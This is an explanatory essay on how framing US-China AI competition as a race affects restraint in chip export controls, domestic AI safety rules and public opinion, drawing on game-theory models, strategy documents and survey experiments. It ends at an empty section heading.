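# How great-power rivalry framing affects restraint in technology exports and domestic AI use

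## What the rivalry framing is and what restraint means

Rivalry framing means describing technology relations between the United States and China chiefly as a contest between great powers in which one side's gain is the other's loss. American administrations of both parties have used it since 2017. Since 2025, the White House has used a sharper version for artificial intelligence, describing the field as a race that the United States has to win.

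A government that sees itself in a race has less reason to hold back. It may sell a powerful system to a questionable buyer, arguing that China would otherwise do so. It may ban exports that pose little danger, or drop safety rules that slow its own companies. It is harder to establish whether the race framing itself pushes governments this way, because China really is a strong competitor, and a government facing one might do all of these things however it described the competition.

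### The official statements

For decades American policy rested on the hope that trade and membership of international institutions would make China more liberal. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) declared that hope mostly false. It said that "great power competition returned" and classed China and Russia as "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to change the international order in their own favour. It attributed some of China's military modernization to its access to American innovation, including American universities. It also described closed states as often faster and more agile than democracies, and as "unencumbered" by truth, privacy protections or the law of armed conflict. This comes close to saying that a democracy's own limits are a handicap, but the 2017 strategy did not make that claim. It also said that Chinese and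 Russian intentions are not necessarily fixed, and that "competition does not always mean hostility".

A month later, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) stated that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern" of American security policy. The department listed AI among the technologies that would decide future wars. It also worried that rivals could get much of this technology too, because it would come from commercial firms.

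Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a 2018 defence bill, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The Washington Times (2021) quoted its central message as "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". In its *Final Report* (2021), however, the commission wrote that the race for AI supremacy is unlike the space race, because AI is a "field of fields" rather than a single breakthrough. Unlike a moon landing, a technology that spreads through the whole economy has no agreed finish line, so it is hard to say when a country has won and may relax.

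The Biden administration deepened the antagonism it had inherited, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts, and in October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips. In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with "Winning the Race" on its cover. The plan opens by describing the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It also revives the comparison NSCAI had rejected, that America must win this race just as it won the space race. Its rationale is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

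The White House based quite different policies on this premise of a race. It recommended fewer rules for American developers and wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It proposed selling the full range of American AI, from chips to finished applications, to every country willing to join an American alliance. But it wanted to deny adversaries advanced computing power, and it called for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

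The broader strategy documents have since become milder. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) aims for a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship" with Beijing, with trade focused on non-sensitive areas. Scott R. Anderson, writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the change "the disappearance of major power competition" as a foreign policy priority. The Pentagon released its own National Defense Strategy in January 2026. In CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, Bonny Lin and Brian Hart found that the department no longer called China a strategic competitor, as it had in 2018 and 2022. The department also said that America does not seek to "strangle or humiliate" the Chinese.

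American strategy still treats technology as a contest. The 2025 security strategy says that one of America's core interests is for its technology and standards, above all in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". The first pillar of the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) is "techno-strategic competition". The administration released that document on 18 August, according to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026). Its one new idea is that "cooperative mutual restraint" can, in some areas, deny rivals an advantage and save American money, and it tells agencies to identify those areas. But its examples are the long-standing bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. It lists AI elsewhere, among the technologies in which America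 must lead.

### The rivalry, the belief and the words

Arguments about rivalry framing often conflate the rivalry itself, officials' beliefs about the rival, and the framing. The rivalry consists of conflicting interests and measurable strengths, such as two armed forces preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. It would exist even if nobody had ever written a strategy document. Officials' beliefs concern what China wants, how close behind it is, and whether it would keep an agreement, and they can be wrong in either direction. The framing is the public description of the rivalry, and officials may choose it for reasons that have little to do with what they believe.

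The January 2026 defence strategy, for example, used softer wording, but the Pentagon kept its plan for a strong defence along the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Lin and Hart at CSIS suspect that the Pentagon muted its language to give President Trump flexibility before a planned visit to China. If they are right, the softer wording is poor evidence that the Pentagon's view of China has softened.

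In 2025, by contrast, the policy changed while the framing stayed the same. The administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and then allowed them. An essay in Phenomenal World credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America gains more if China depends on American-designed chips than if it goes without them. Both the ban and its repeal had defenders who spoke of beating China, so the framing did not settle the decision. It may still have limited the reasons people could give in public. The same essay notes that when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should get leading American hardware.

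### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint means choosing to use, sell or restrict a technology less than one could. A government can make one of these choices without making the others.

Restraint in selling means withholding a technology from buyers who may misuse it, even when doing so harms commercial or diplomatic interests. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, over its role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. American suppliers lost business as a result.

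Restraint in restricting exports means limiting controls to what a stated security purpose needs. According to the White House's 2026 science and technology strategy, the government took a small step of this kind in January, when it simplified its controls on drone exports to allies and partners whose own controls are strong.

Restraint at home means the limits a country sets on its AI developers and on its government's use of AI for surveillance and military purposes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

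Restraint in selling and restraint in restricting can conflict. If Washington refuses to sell its best AI chips to China, that is restraint in selling, even if the motive is partly to stay ahead. But China can get around the refusal by buying slightly weaker chips in larger numbers, renting computing power abroad, or buying the machines to make its own chips. To close each gap, officials add items to the list of controlled goods, and many of those items also go into cars, phones and hospital equipment. At some point the list covers far more than the original purpose needed, and officials are no longer showing restraint in restricting. The Action Plan's proposal to control the sub-systems of chipmaking machines moves in that direction, whatever its merits. But if officials shorten the list, some of the items they remove will reach buyers who misuse them. The claim that rivalry "reduces restraint"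 is therefore too vague to test until one specifies which kind of restraint is meant.

### How an American export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls on commercial products with possible military uses.

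A company that wants to export first checks its product against a control list, which describes goods by their technical properties. For AI chips, the main property is processing performance. The company then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Most exports need no licence. If one is needed, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. For some goods and countries, BIS announces beforehand that it will presume denial, which comes close to a ban. Licensing policy therefore matters as much as the list, and officials can tighten or loosen it without changing the list.

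The Entity List controls exports by buyer. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign companies, institutes and individuals it names, often even for ordinary goods that other customers can buy freely. Hikvision has been on it since 2019. A committee of several departments decides who goes on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so the list would tend to grow even with no rivalry at all.

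The Foreign Direct Product Rule reaches furthest. It extends American control to certain goods that foreign factories make using American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory relies on American tools, so the rule can stop a Taiwanese company from selling chips made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer. In 2020, Washington used it to cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from its main chip supplier, Taiwan's TSMC. The White House's Action Plan names the rule, along with tariffs, as a tool to use on allies that "backfill", meaning that they sell China what American firms may not. Restraint in applying export restrictions therefore concerns other countries' trade as well as America's own.

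### How words could loosen limits

In political science, securitization theory explains how the way an issue is described can change what a government is able to do. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified and ordinary objections lose force.

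They divide a successful case into three steps. First, someone with authority presents an issue as an existential threat to something the audience values, such as the state or its way of life. The actor then takes emergency action, arguing that normal procedure is too slow or too weak for the danger. Finally, the actor breaks free of rules that would otherwise bind it, which changes its relations with others. The attempt succeeds only if the people who matter accept the claim.

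The theory helps test loose claims about AI and China. Calling AI a race, or subsidizing chip factories through an ordinary act of Congress, is competition and need not be securitization. A 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years came closer. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that supporters warned of losing the AI arms race to China without the measure. The House of Representatives passed it, but it never became law. The case had a threat claim and an exceptional measure, but the audience did not agree, so judging by the speeches alone would overstate their effect.

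### Three useful comparisons

When an official invokes China and then drops a safety rule, the rivalry framing may have caused the decision. The official may instead have been responding to China's actual progress and describing it correctly. Commercial interests may also be the cause, since the companies that promoted the race story, as the AI Now Institute documents, stood to gain from lighter rules. Showing that the framing matters requires cases where the framing differs while Chinese capabilities and commercial interests stay roughly the same. Three comparisons come close to this.

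Randomized experiments give the cleanest evidence of the framing's effect. Researchers randomly assign people to read a policy question either with or without a description of the issue as a contest with China. China's actual strength is the same for both groups, and lobbyists haven't targeted only one of them, so a difference in their answers must come from the wording. However, answering a survey differs from making policy, because respondents answer within minutes and bear no responsibility for the result.

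Another approach is to compare the same government's behavior when relations are warmer and colder. The second Trump administration, for example, used the language of a race in July 2025 and gentler language in its documents the following winter. But this comparison is hard to interpret because relations do not warm at random. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that American industry and weapons makers need, and Nvidia had been pressing for sales for months. If Washington loosened chip controls in that period, Chinese leverage or pressure from Nvidia could explain it just as well as a change of tone.

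The remaining comparison is with similar decisions in which nobody invokes China, and the Action Plan contains one. For AI developers, the plan cites the global race and recommends removing rules. At the end of the plan, the White House turns to companies that make DNA to order, whose products someone could misuse, with AI's help, to build a pathogen. Here it cites "malicious actors" and no rival power, and it recommends requiring institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. The same officials made both recommendations in the same month, but the comparison is suggestive at best, because DNA suppliers are a much smaller lobby than AI developers and a man-made plague is easier to picture than most dangers from an AI model.

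## Why rivals find restraint costly, and what China is aiming for

A government may want the same outcome as its rival and still refuse to hold back, because restraint often benefits it only if the rival holds back too. Political scientists studied this problem with navies and nuclear weapons long before anyone applied it to AI. Their reasoning helps show where rivalry framing could change a decision.

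### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. The hunt can collapse even though everyone prefers the stag, because each hunter will stay only if he expects the others to stay, and he may suspect that one of them cannot resist a rabbit. Voicing that suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others reason to think he is about to leave, and so a reason to leave first.

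States also face the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. The dilemma is worse when leaders do not recognize it. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that only aggressors need fear the NATO treaty. A government that believes this about its own arms will take a rival's protests as an admission of aggressive intent.

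Jervis also found a case in which officials overlooked the option of mutual restraint. In a 1903 army memo, a British official considered building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He compared three outcomes (only Britain builds, only Russia builds, both build) and concluded that Britain should build, without considering that neither country might.

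Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* applies the dilemma to technology. It describes a snowball effect in which Washington tightens its controls to keep its lead and a cornered China looks for its own leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Hunters in a stag hunt don't mind how much the others gain, but states may mind a great deal. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that concern about relative gains, meaning a state's gains compared with its rival's, limits cooperation. A state will turn down even a large benefit if its partner would benefit more, because its safety depends on its relative strength. Grieco defined a state's utility as its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, and he thought *k* was above zero even between allies.

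Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula permits some cooperation that his verbal argument rules out. Suppose that cooperation brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the first state should refuse. But with *k* at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is just above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had left out what happens if the state refuses. A country that expects a common enemy to destroy it will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

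Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that their effect shrinks as the number of states grows. Among many states, one that rejects a good bargain because its partner gains more will fall behind all the others that accepted similar bargains. In the exchange published as Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions.

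AI resembles both situations, depending on the transaction. Two countries lead in the most advanced models, so Grieco's worry applies there if it applies anywhere. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) similarly argues that the United States and China compete for first place, while other countries can get the AI they need without building the best models. Sales of chips and software to those other countries look more like Snidal's many-player case. Treating every AI deal as a move against China applies two-player logic to these sales, where it is weakest.

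### A worked example

Suppose two governments each choose between restraint at home, which means slowing their AI developers enough to test and secure their systems, and letting those developers race. In each cell below, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented, but they are ranked as in the stag hunt. Both sides do best when both show restraint, and a side does worst when it shows restraint alone.

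Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will show restraint. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it shows restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it races. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. Even a government that doesn't want to beat anyone will race if it thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to show restraint.

Suppose each side now subtracts λ times the other side's payoff from its own. At λ = 0 each side cares only about its own payoff, and at λ = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two. Joint restraint is now worth 4 − 4λ to each side and joint racing 2 − 2λ. A lone racer still gets 3, because its rival gets nothing, and a lone restrainer gets −3λ. By the same comparison as before, restraint is worth choosing only if *p* is at least (2 + λ)/(3 − 3λ). This threshold is 0.78 when λ is 0.1 and 1 when λ is 0.25.

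When λ is above 0.25, a government does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will show restraint. Both governments would still prefer joint restraint to joint racing as long as λ is below 1. Between these values, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Grieco's *k* measures the same attitude on another scale, since λ equals *k*/(1 + *k*). The tipping point of 0.25 corresponds to a *k* of one third. So restraint can fail in this example even when rivalry is not the governments' main concern. This result depends on the invented numbers, though. If a lone racer earned 2 instead of 3, joint restraint could survive up to a λ of 0.5.

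Rivalry framing can affect either λ or *p*. When officials describe AI as a contest for global dominance, they encourage people to count China's gains as American losses, which raises λ, and when they describe China as already racing, they lower *p*. Better information about China can correct a mistaken *p* but cannot help if λ is above the tipping point. Below the tipping point, "both restrain" and "both race" are each stable, and which one occurs depends on what the two governments expect of each other.

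Beliefs about AI can also change the payoffs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by what people expect from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Followers of the "dominance doctrine" think that whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. For them, restraining alone is worth far less than 0. If it is worth −10, *p* must be at least 0.92 for restraint to be the better choice, even if λ is 0. Followers of the "extinction doctrine" expect humans to lose control of superintelligence no matter who builds it. If racing by either country leaves both at −10, a government gains nothing by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. Two officials who distrust China equally could therefore give opposite advice if they hold different doctrines.

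The example is much simpler than the real situation. Its two players choose only once, while real governments choose repeatedly and can respond to what they see. Jervis notes that splitting one large bargain into many small ones limits what either side can lose if the other cheats. The example also treats the two countries as equals, although the United States is ahead, and treats a government and its AI companies as one player with one set of interests. Finally, it makes restraint all or nothing, when developers can be more or less careful.

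### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses that last point by letting developers choose how careful to be. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

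In the simplest version, teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting someone else win. But the cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway (probability 1/*n*). Teams stop cutting when the added danger offsets the gain, at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that figure is above 1.

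When μ, the weight of skill relative to recklessness, is 1 and enmity is full, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose full safety, and the risk with five teams drops to 60%. A higher μ also lowers the risk.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, one third if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know each other's as well. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. When enmity and μ are both low, though, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can make the race safer if each team knows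 only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Enmity plays roughly the same role here as λ did in the two-country game, and Armstrong and colleagues regard it as something people can change, for instance by sharing discoveries or merging projects. Politicians who describe a rival's success as a catastrophe increase it. The result about information is harder to turn into advice because it concerns only knowledge of how capable a rival is, while a government deciding whether to trust its rival also wants to know how careful the rival is being. Secrecy about capabilities might calm the race but make that trust harder to build, a problem the three researchers acknowledge.

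### Three dangers of racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American drive for superintelligence would carry three risks. The most obvious is that the United States might lose, since a race has at most one winner.

The second danger is war. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might be tempted to automate its decision to launch. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could go into a confrontation believing they would win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack before that happened. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet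 missiles in Cuba.

The third danger is that people lose control of AI. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that a very capable AI pursues the goals they intend. A race would leave less time and money for solving that problem, make joint research with China harder and favour whoever took the fewest precautions. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of the NSCAI, that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. In the race model, such officials would have an enmity close to 1.

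Some people favour racing because they worry about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on safety. The race model partly supports him, because when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead. But the leader in the model takes more care because it wants to avoid disaster. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, since it has shown little concern about controlling superintelligence. They also think Aschenbrenner assumed that China would not strike first. His argument supports having a lead more than it supports announcing a race, because an announcement may prompt the rival to speed up and shrink the lead.

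### What Beijing is aiming for

The danger to the United States of holding back depends heavily on *p*, and therefore on what China is trying to do. Americans who talk about an AI race usually assume that Beijing wants to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, collects much of the evidence against that assumption.

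China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI applications through industry, and its most urgent aim is to strengthen an economy with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests less of an endpoint. The government has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

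The absence of AGI from a public document about industry is weak evidence of what China's leadership or army wants. The failure to pool computing power is better evidence because it concerns what China does rather than what it publishes, but it is also what we might see if China wanted to race and couldn't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. American export controls are part of the reason they have fewer chips. If scarcity explains China's choices, those choices are a poor guide to what it would do with more hardware.

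Chinese companies sound more ambitious than the planners. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies working explicitly towards superintelligence. Transformer argues that these companies spend far less than Western labs: Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a Chinese start-up against one of the best-funded companies in America. Alibaba would be a harder test of the argument, because it can draw on its own large business. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, both think that true AGI needs a body with which to act in the physical world, which would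 mean that adding more chips to language models will not produce it.

China's armed forces want AI too. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and Späth describes AI already choosing targets or guiding weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. No large military could ignore that. But a drone does not need general intelligence to follow a tank. China could compete as hard as it can in military AI without trying to build superintelligence, so American officials should not treat its military AI work as proof that it is pursuing superintelligence.

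There are signs of movement both toward and away from a race. The Five-Year Plan mentions general AI, which the AI+ Initiative did not, a small shift in official language. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. But the Wall Street Journal reported in spring 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks about AI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though that could change. They also think AI coding tools may be an early stage of AI improving itself, and the more obvious that process becomes, the harder it will be for Beijing to keep treating AI like electricity.

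Späth's view of the stakes is much closer to Washington's. He writes that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and that the best models, the most computing power and the most talent help decide which country dominates. If so, Beijing has a reason to race regardless of what its planners have written. But Späth also finds that open models, which anyone can download, keep catching up with the leaders within months. It is hard to see how first place can be decisive while that continues. He expects this pattern to last only "for now", and companies are trying to stop others from copying their best systems.

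### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, and some are technology companies with policies to promote. He calls the story a dangerous fiction because it could become self-fulfilling. An article in Transformer reaches the same conclusion, but it is based largely on a paper its writer wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support.

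In theory, when American leaders announce a race, Beijing becomes less confident that the United States will restrain itself, and so has more reason to race. Once it does, the Americans who predicted a race turn out to be right. As in a stag hunt, this can happen even if nobody lies or wants a race.

There is little evidence that this has happened. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. That is the kind of effect Ó hÉigeartaigh predicts, but it is only one remark. The effects of American rhetoric are also hard to separate from those of American policy. The chip controls of October 2022 gave China a strong reason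 to build its own industry, and would have done so however Washington had described them. The escalation in Rhodium's account likewise consists of controls and countermeasures, and does not depend on rhetoric.

"Fiction" is also too strong a word for the competition as a whole. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, but calls the competition with China real. Ó hÉigeartaigh grants, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI may at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Despite his title, he claims only that China is not now running the particular race that Americans describe.

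Defence planners usually reply that prudent governments prepare for what a rival could do, whatever the rival says it wants. Jervis gives them good grounds. Even a state that is content today cannot bind its successors, since leaders and their opportunities change. British leaders in the 1930s wrongly believed that Hitler had only limited grievances, and adopted a policy that would have been sensible if they had been right. If an American government trusted the AI+ Initiative and turned out to be wrong, it might not have time to recover.

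If both governments follow this rule and plan against the worst the other could do, each sets *p* near zero and races, even if both would have kept to restraint. Planning for capabilities also means counting their limits. A planner who points to Chinese models only months behind the American ones should also account for the chips and money that China lacks.

Jervis suggests a less drastic form of caution. States that can survive being cheated can wait for clearer signs of a rival's intentions instead of reacting to the first ambiguous one. Beijing pooling the country's computing power would be a fairly clear sign, and a verified agreement could supply others. But waiting is safe only if the United States could respond in time. Aschenbrenner thought that once AI began to improve itself, a lead of a few months could be decisive, which would make waiting for proof reckless. If followers keep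 catching up as fast as they do in Späth's account, a few months' delay would do the United States very little harm.

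## What experiments and polls show about public opinion

Rivalry framing could weaken restraint by changing what voters want. Americans who hear that AI is a race with China may accept weapons they would otherwise reject, or stop asking for safety rules. Researchers have run experiments on the weapons question since the 2010s. Most of the evidence on safety rules comes from polls, which seem to contradict one another because they asked different questions.

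### Weapons that other countries are building

The experiments began with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that a majority opposed them. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how far that opposition depended on context. Among respondents asked a plain question, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% were in favour. Support was higher among those who first read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that other countries were developing them. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz later told students that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that America's adversaries already have the technology. That overstates the effect, since many respondents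 stayed opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective.

Carpenter objected that such wording leads respondents, since some people will approve of a weapon if a survey tells them it is needed. She also complained that Horowitz had offered reasons in favour but none against, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz replied that he wanted to know how political arguments would shift opinion, not to measure the public's conscience, and that some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. This is a good answer for a study of rivalry framing, because a politician who invokes China is also leading the audience. Carpenter's second complaint is still partly valid. Voters in a real debate also hear from the other side, so the effect of a single unanswered argument is probably an upper limit. Horowitz also used a convenience sample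 of people who were easy to recruit, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to opinion in the whole country.

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, repeated the test with 2,500 Americans when people knew more about AI and had more reason to worry about war. Respondents became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons if they learned that either rivals or allies were already developing them. An ally's weapons are not a threat, so fear of a rival cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may conclude that a weapon is acceptable, or unavoidable, once other countries have it.

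Gallup questioned 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported American development of autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it, almost exactly as in Horowitz's plain group nine years earlier. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, support rose to 53%, opposition fell to 32%, and the share strongly in favour roughly doubled, to 25%. The question referred only to "other nations", although the Axios headline names China. A news report about a foreign weapons programme might well move people by less than 14 points, because asking them to imagine one specific change makes the intended contrast hard to miss.

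### One-sided and mutual restraint

DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that hearing about competition from other countries did not change people's support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

This result fits the stag hunt, where news of a rival's weapon makes holding back alone look worse but doesn't make an agreement that binds both sides look worse. If the public reasons this way, rivalry framing reduces support for one-sided restraint but not for mutual restraint. However, the study may simply have missed a small effect, or people may approve of cooperation in surveys without thinking much about its drawbacks.

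*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented 1,202 adults with arguments for and against a treaty that would require a human to decide whether a weapon fires, with inspections by a UN agency. The argument for the treaty convinced 81% of respondents, but 60% were also convinced by an argument that countries that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage. The opposing argument also included claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and would keep soldiers safer, so the survey can't show how many people were responding to the concern about rivals.

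A poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project found that 74% of American respondents, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Public support for mutual restraint may therefore be wide but conditional, and a government that wanted to use it would have to explain how it would detect violations.

### A message about staying ahead of China

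The weapons experiments told people what other countries were building. The closest thing to a test of the framing itself is an experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which GovAI, then a research group at the University of Oxford, published in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

Zhang and Dafoe had 2,000 Americans read that an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. They then divided the respondents at random into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more. Another read that military and technology leaders wanted more investment to keep America ahead, and that a leaked memo compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. A third read that racing could cause catastrophic accidents, followed by a warning from Elon Musk about World War Three. The fourth read the same paragraph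 about accidents, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking on AI's dangers and potential for good.

Everyone then rated two statements. One said that America should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. These are the results in GovAI's *Appendix B*, weighted to represent American adults:

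| Message | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Dangers of racing, with Musk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Dangers of racing, with Hawking | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The message about staying ahead had no clear effect on agreement with either statement, and any shift on military AI was in the direction opposite to the one intended. Of the three messages, only the Musk message had a clear effect. GovAI reported that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%.

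The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The 27% matches the fall in the average score, on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. If "don't know" answers count as the overall average, as in GovAI's *Appendix A*, the score drops from about 0.61 to 0.45, a 27% fall when calculated from the unrounded scores. But that percentage depends on where zero is on the scale. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the average would drop from 3.61 to 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. The message moved only a small number of people, mostly from strong agreement towards disagreement.

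There is also reason to doubt that the warning about accidents swayed the Musk group, because the Hawking group read the same warning and showed no effect. Musk's mention of a world war may have mattered, or the result may be due to chance, since the experiment compared three messages on two statements and found one effect.

The failure of the stay-ahead message also needs a caveat, because everyone in the experiment saw some rivalry framing. Even the comparison group had just read about an arms race with China, and the statement about military AI mentioned falling behind China. Zhang and Dafoe showed that further rivalry framing adds little after a first exposure, but their experiment didn't measure the effect of that first exposure.

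The respondents also saw less conflict between competing and cooperating than politicians usually do. Whether they wanted more military AI was almost unrelated to whether they wanted cooperation with China (the correlation was −0.05).

### Whether it matters who the rival is

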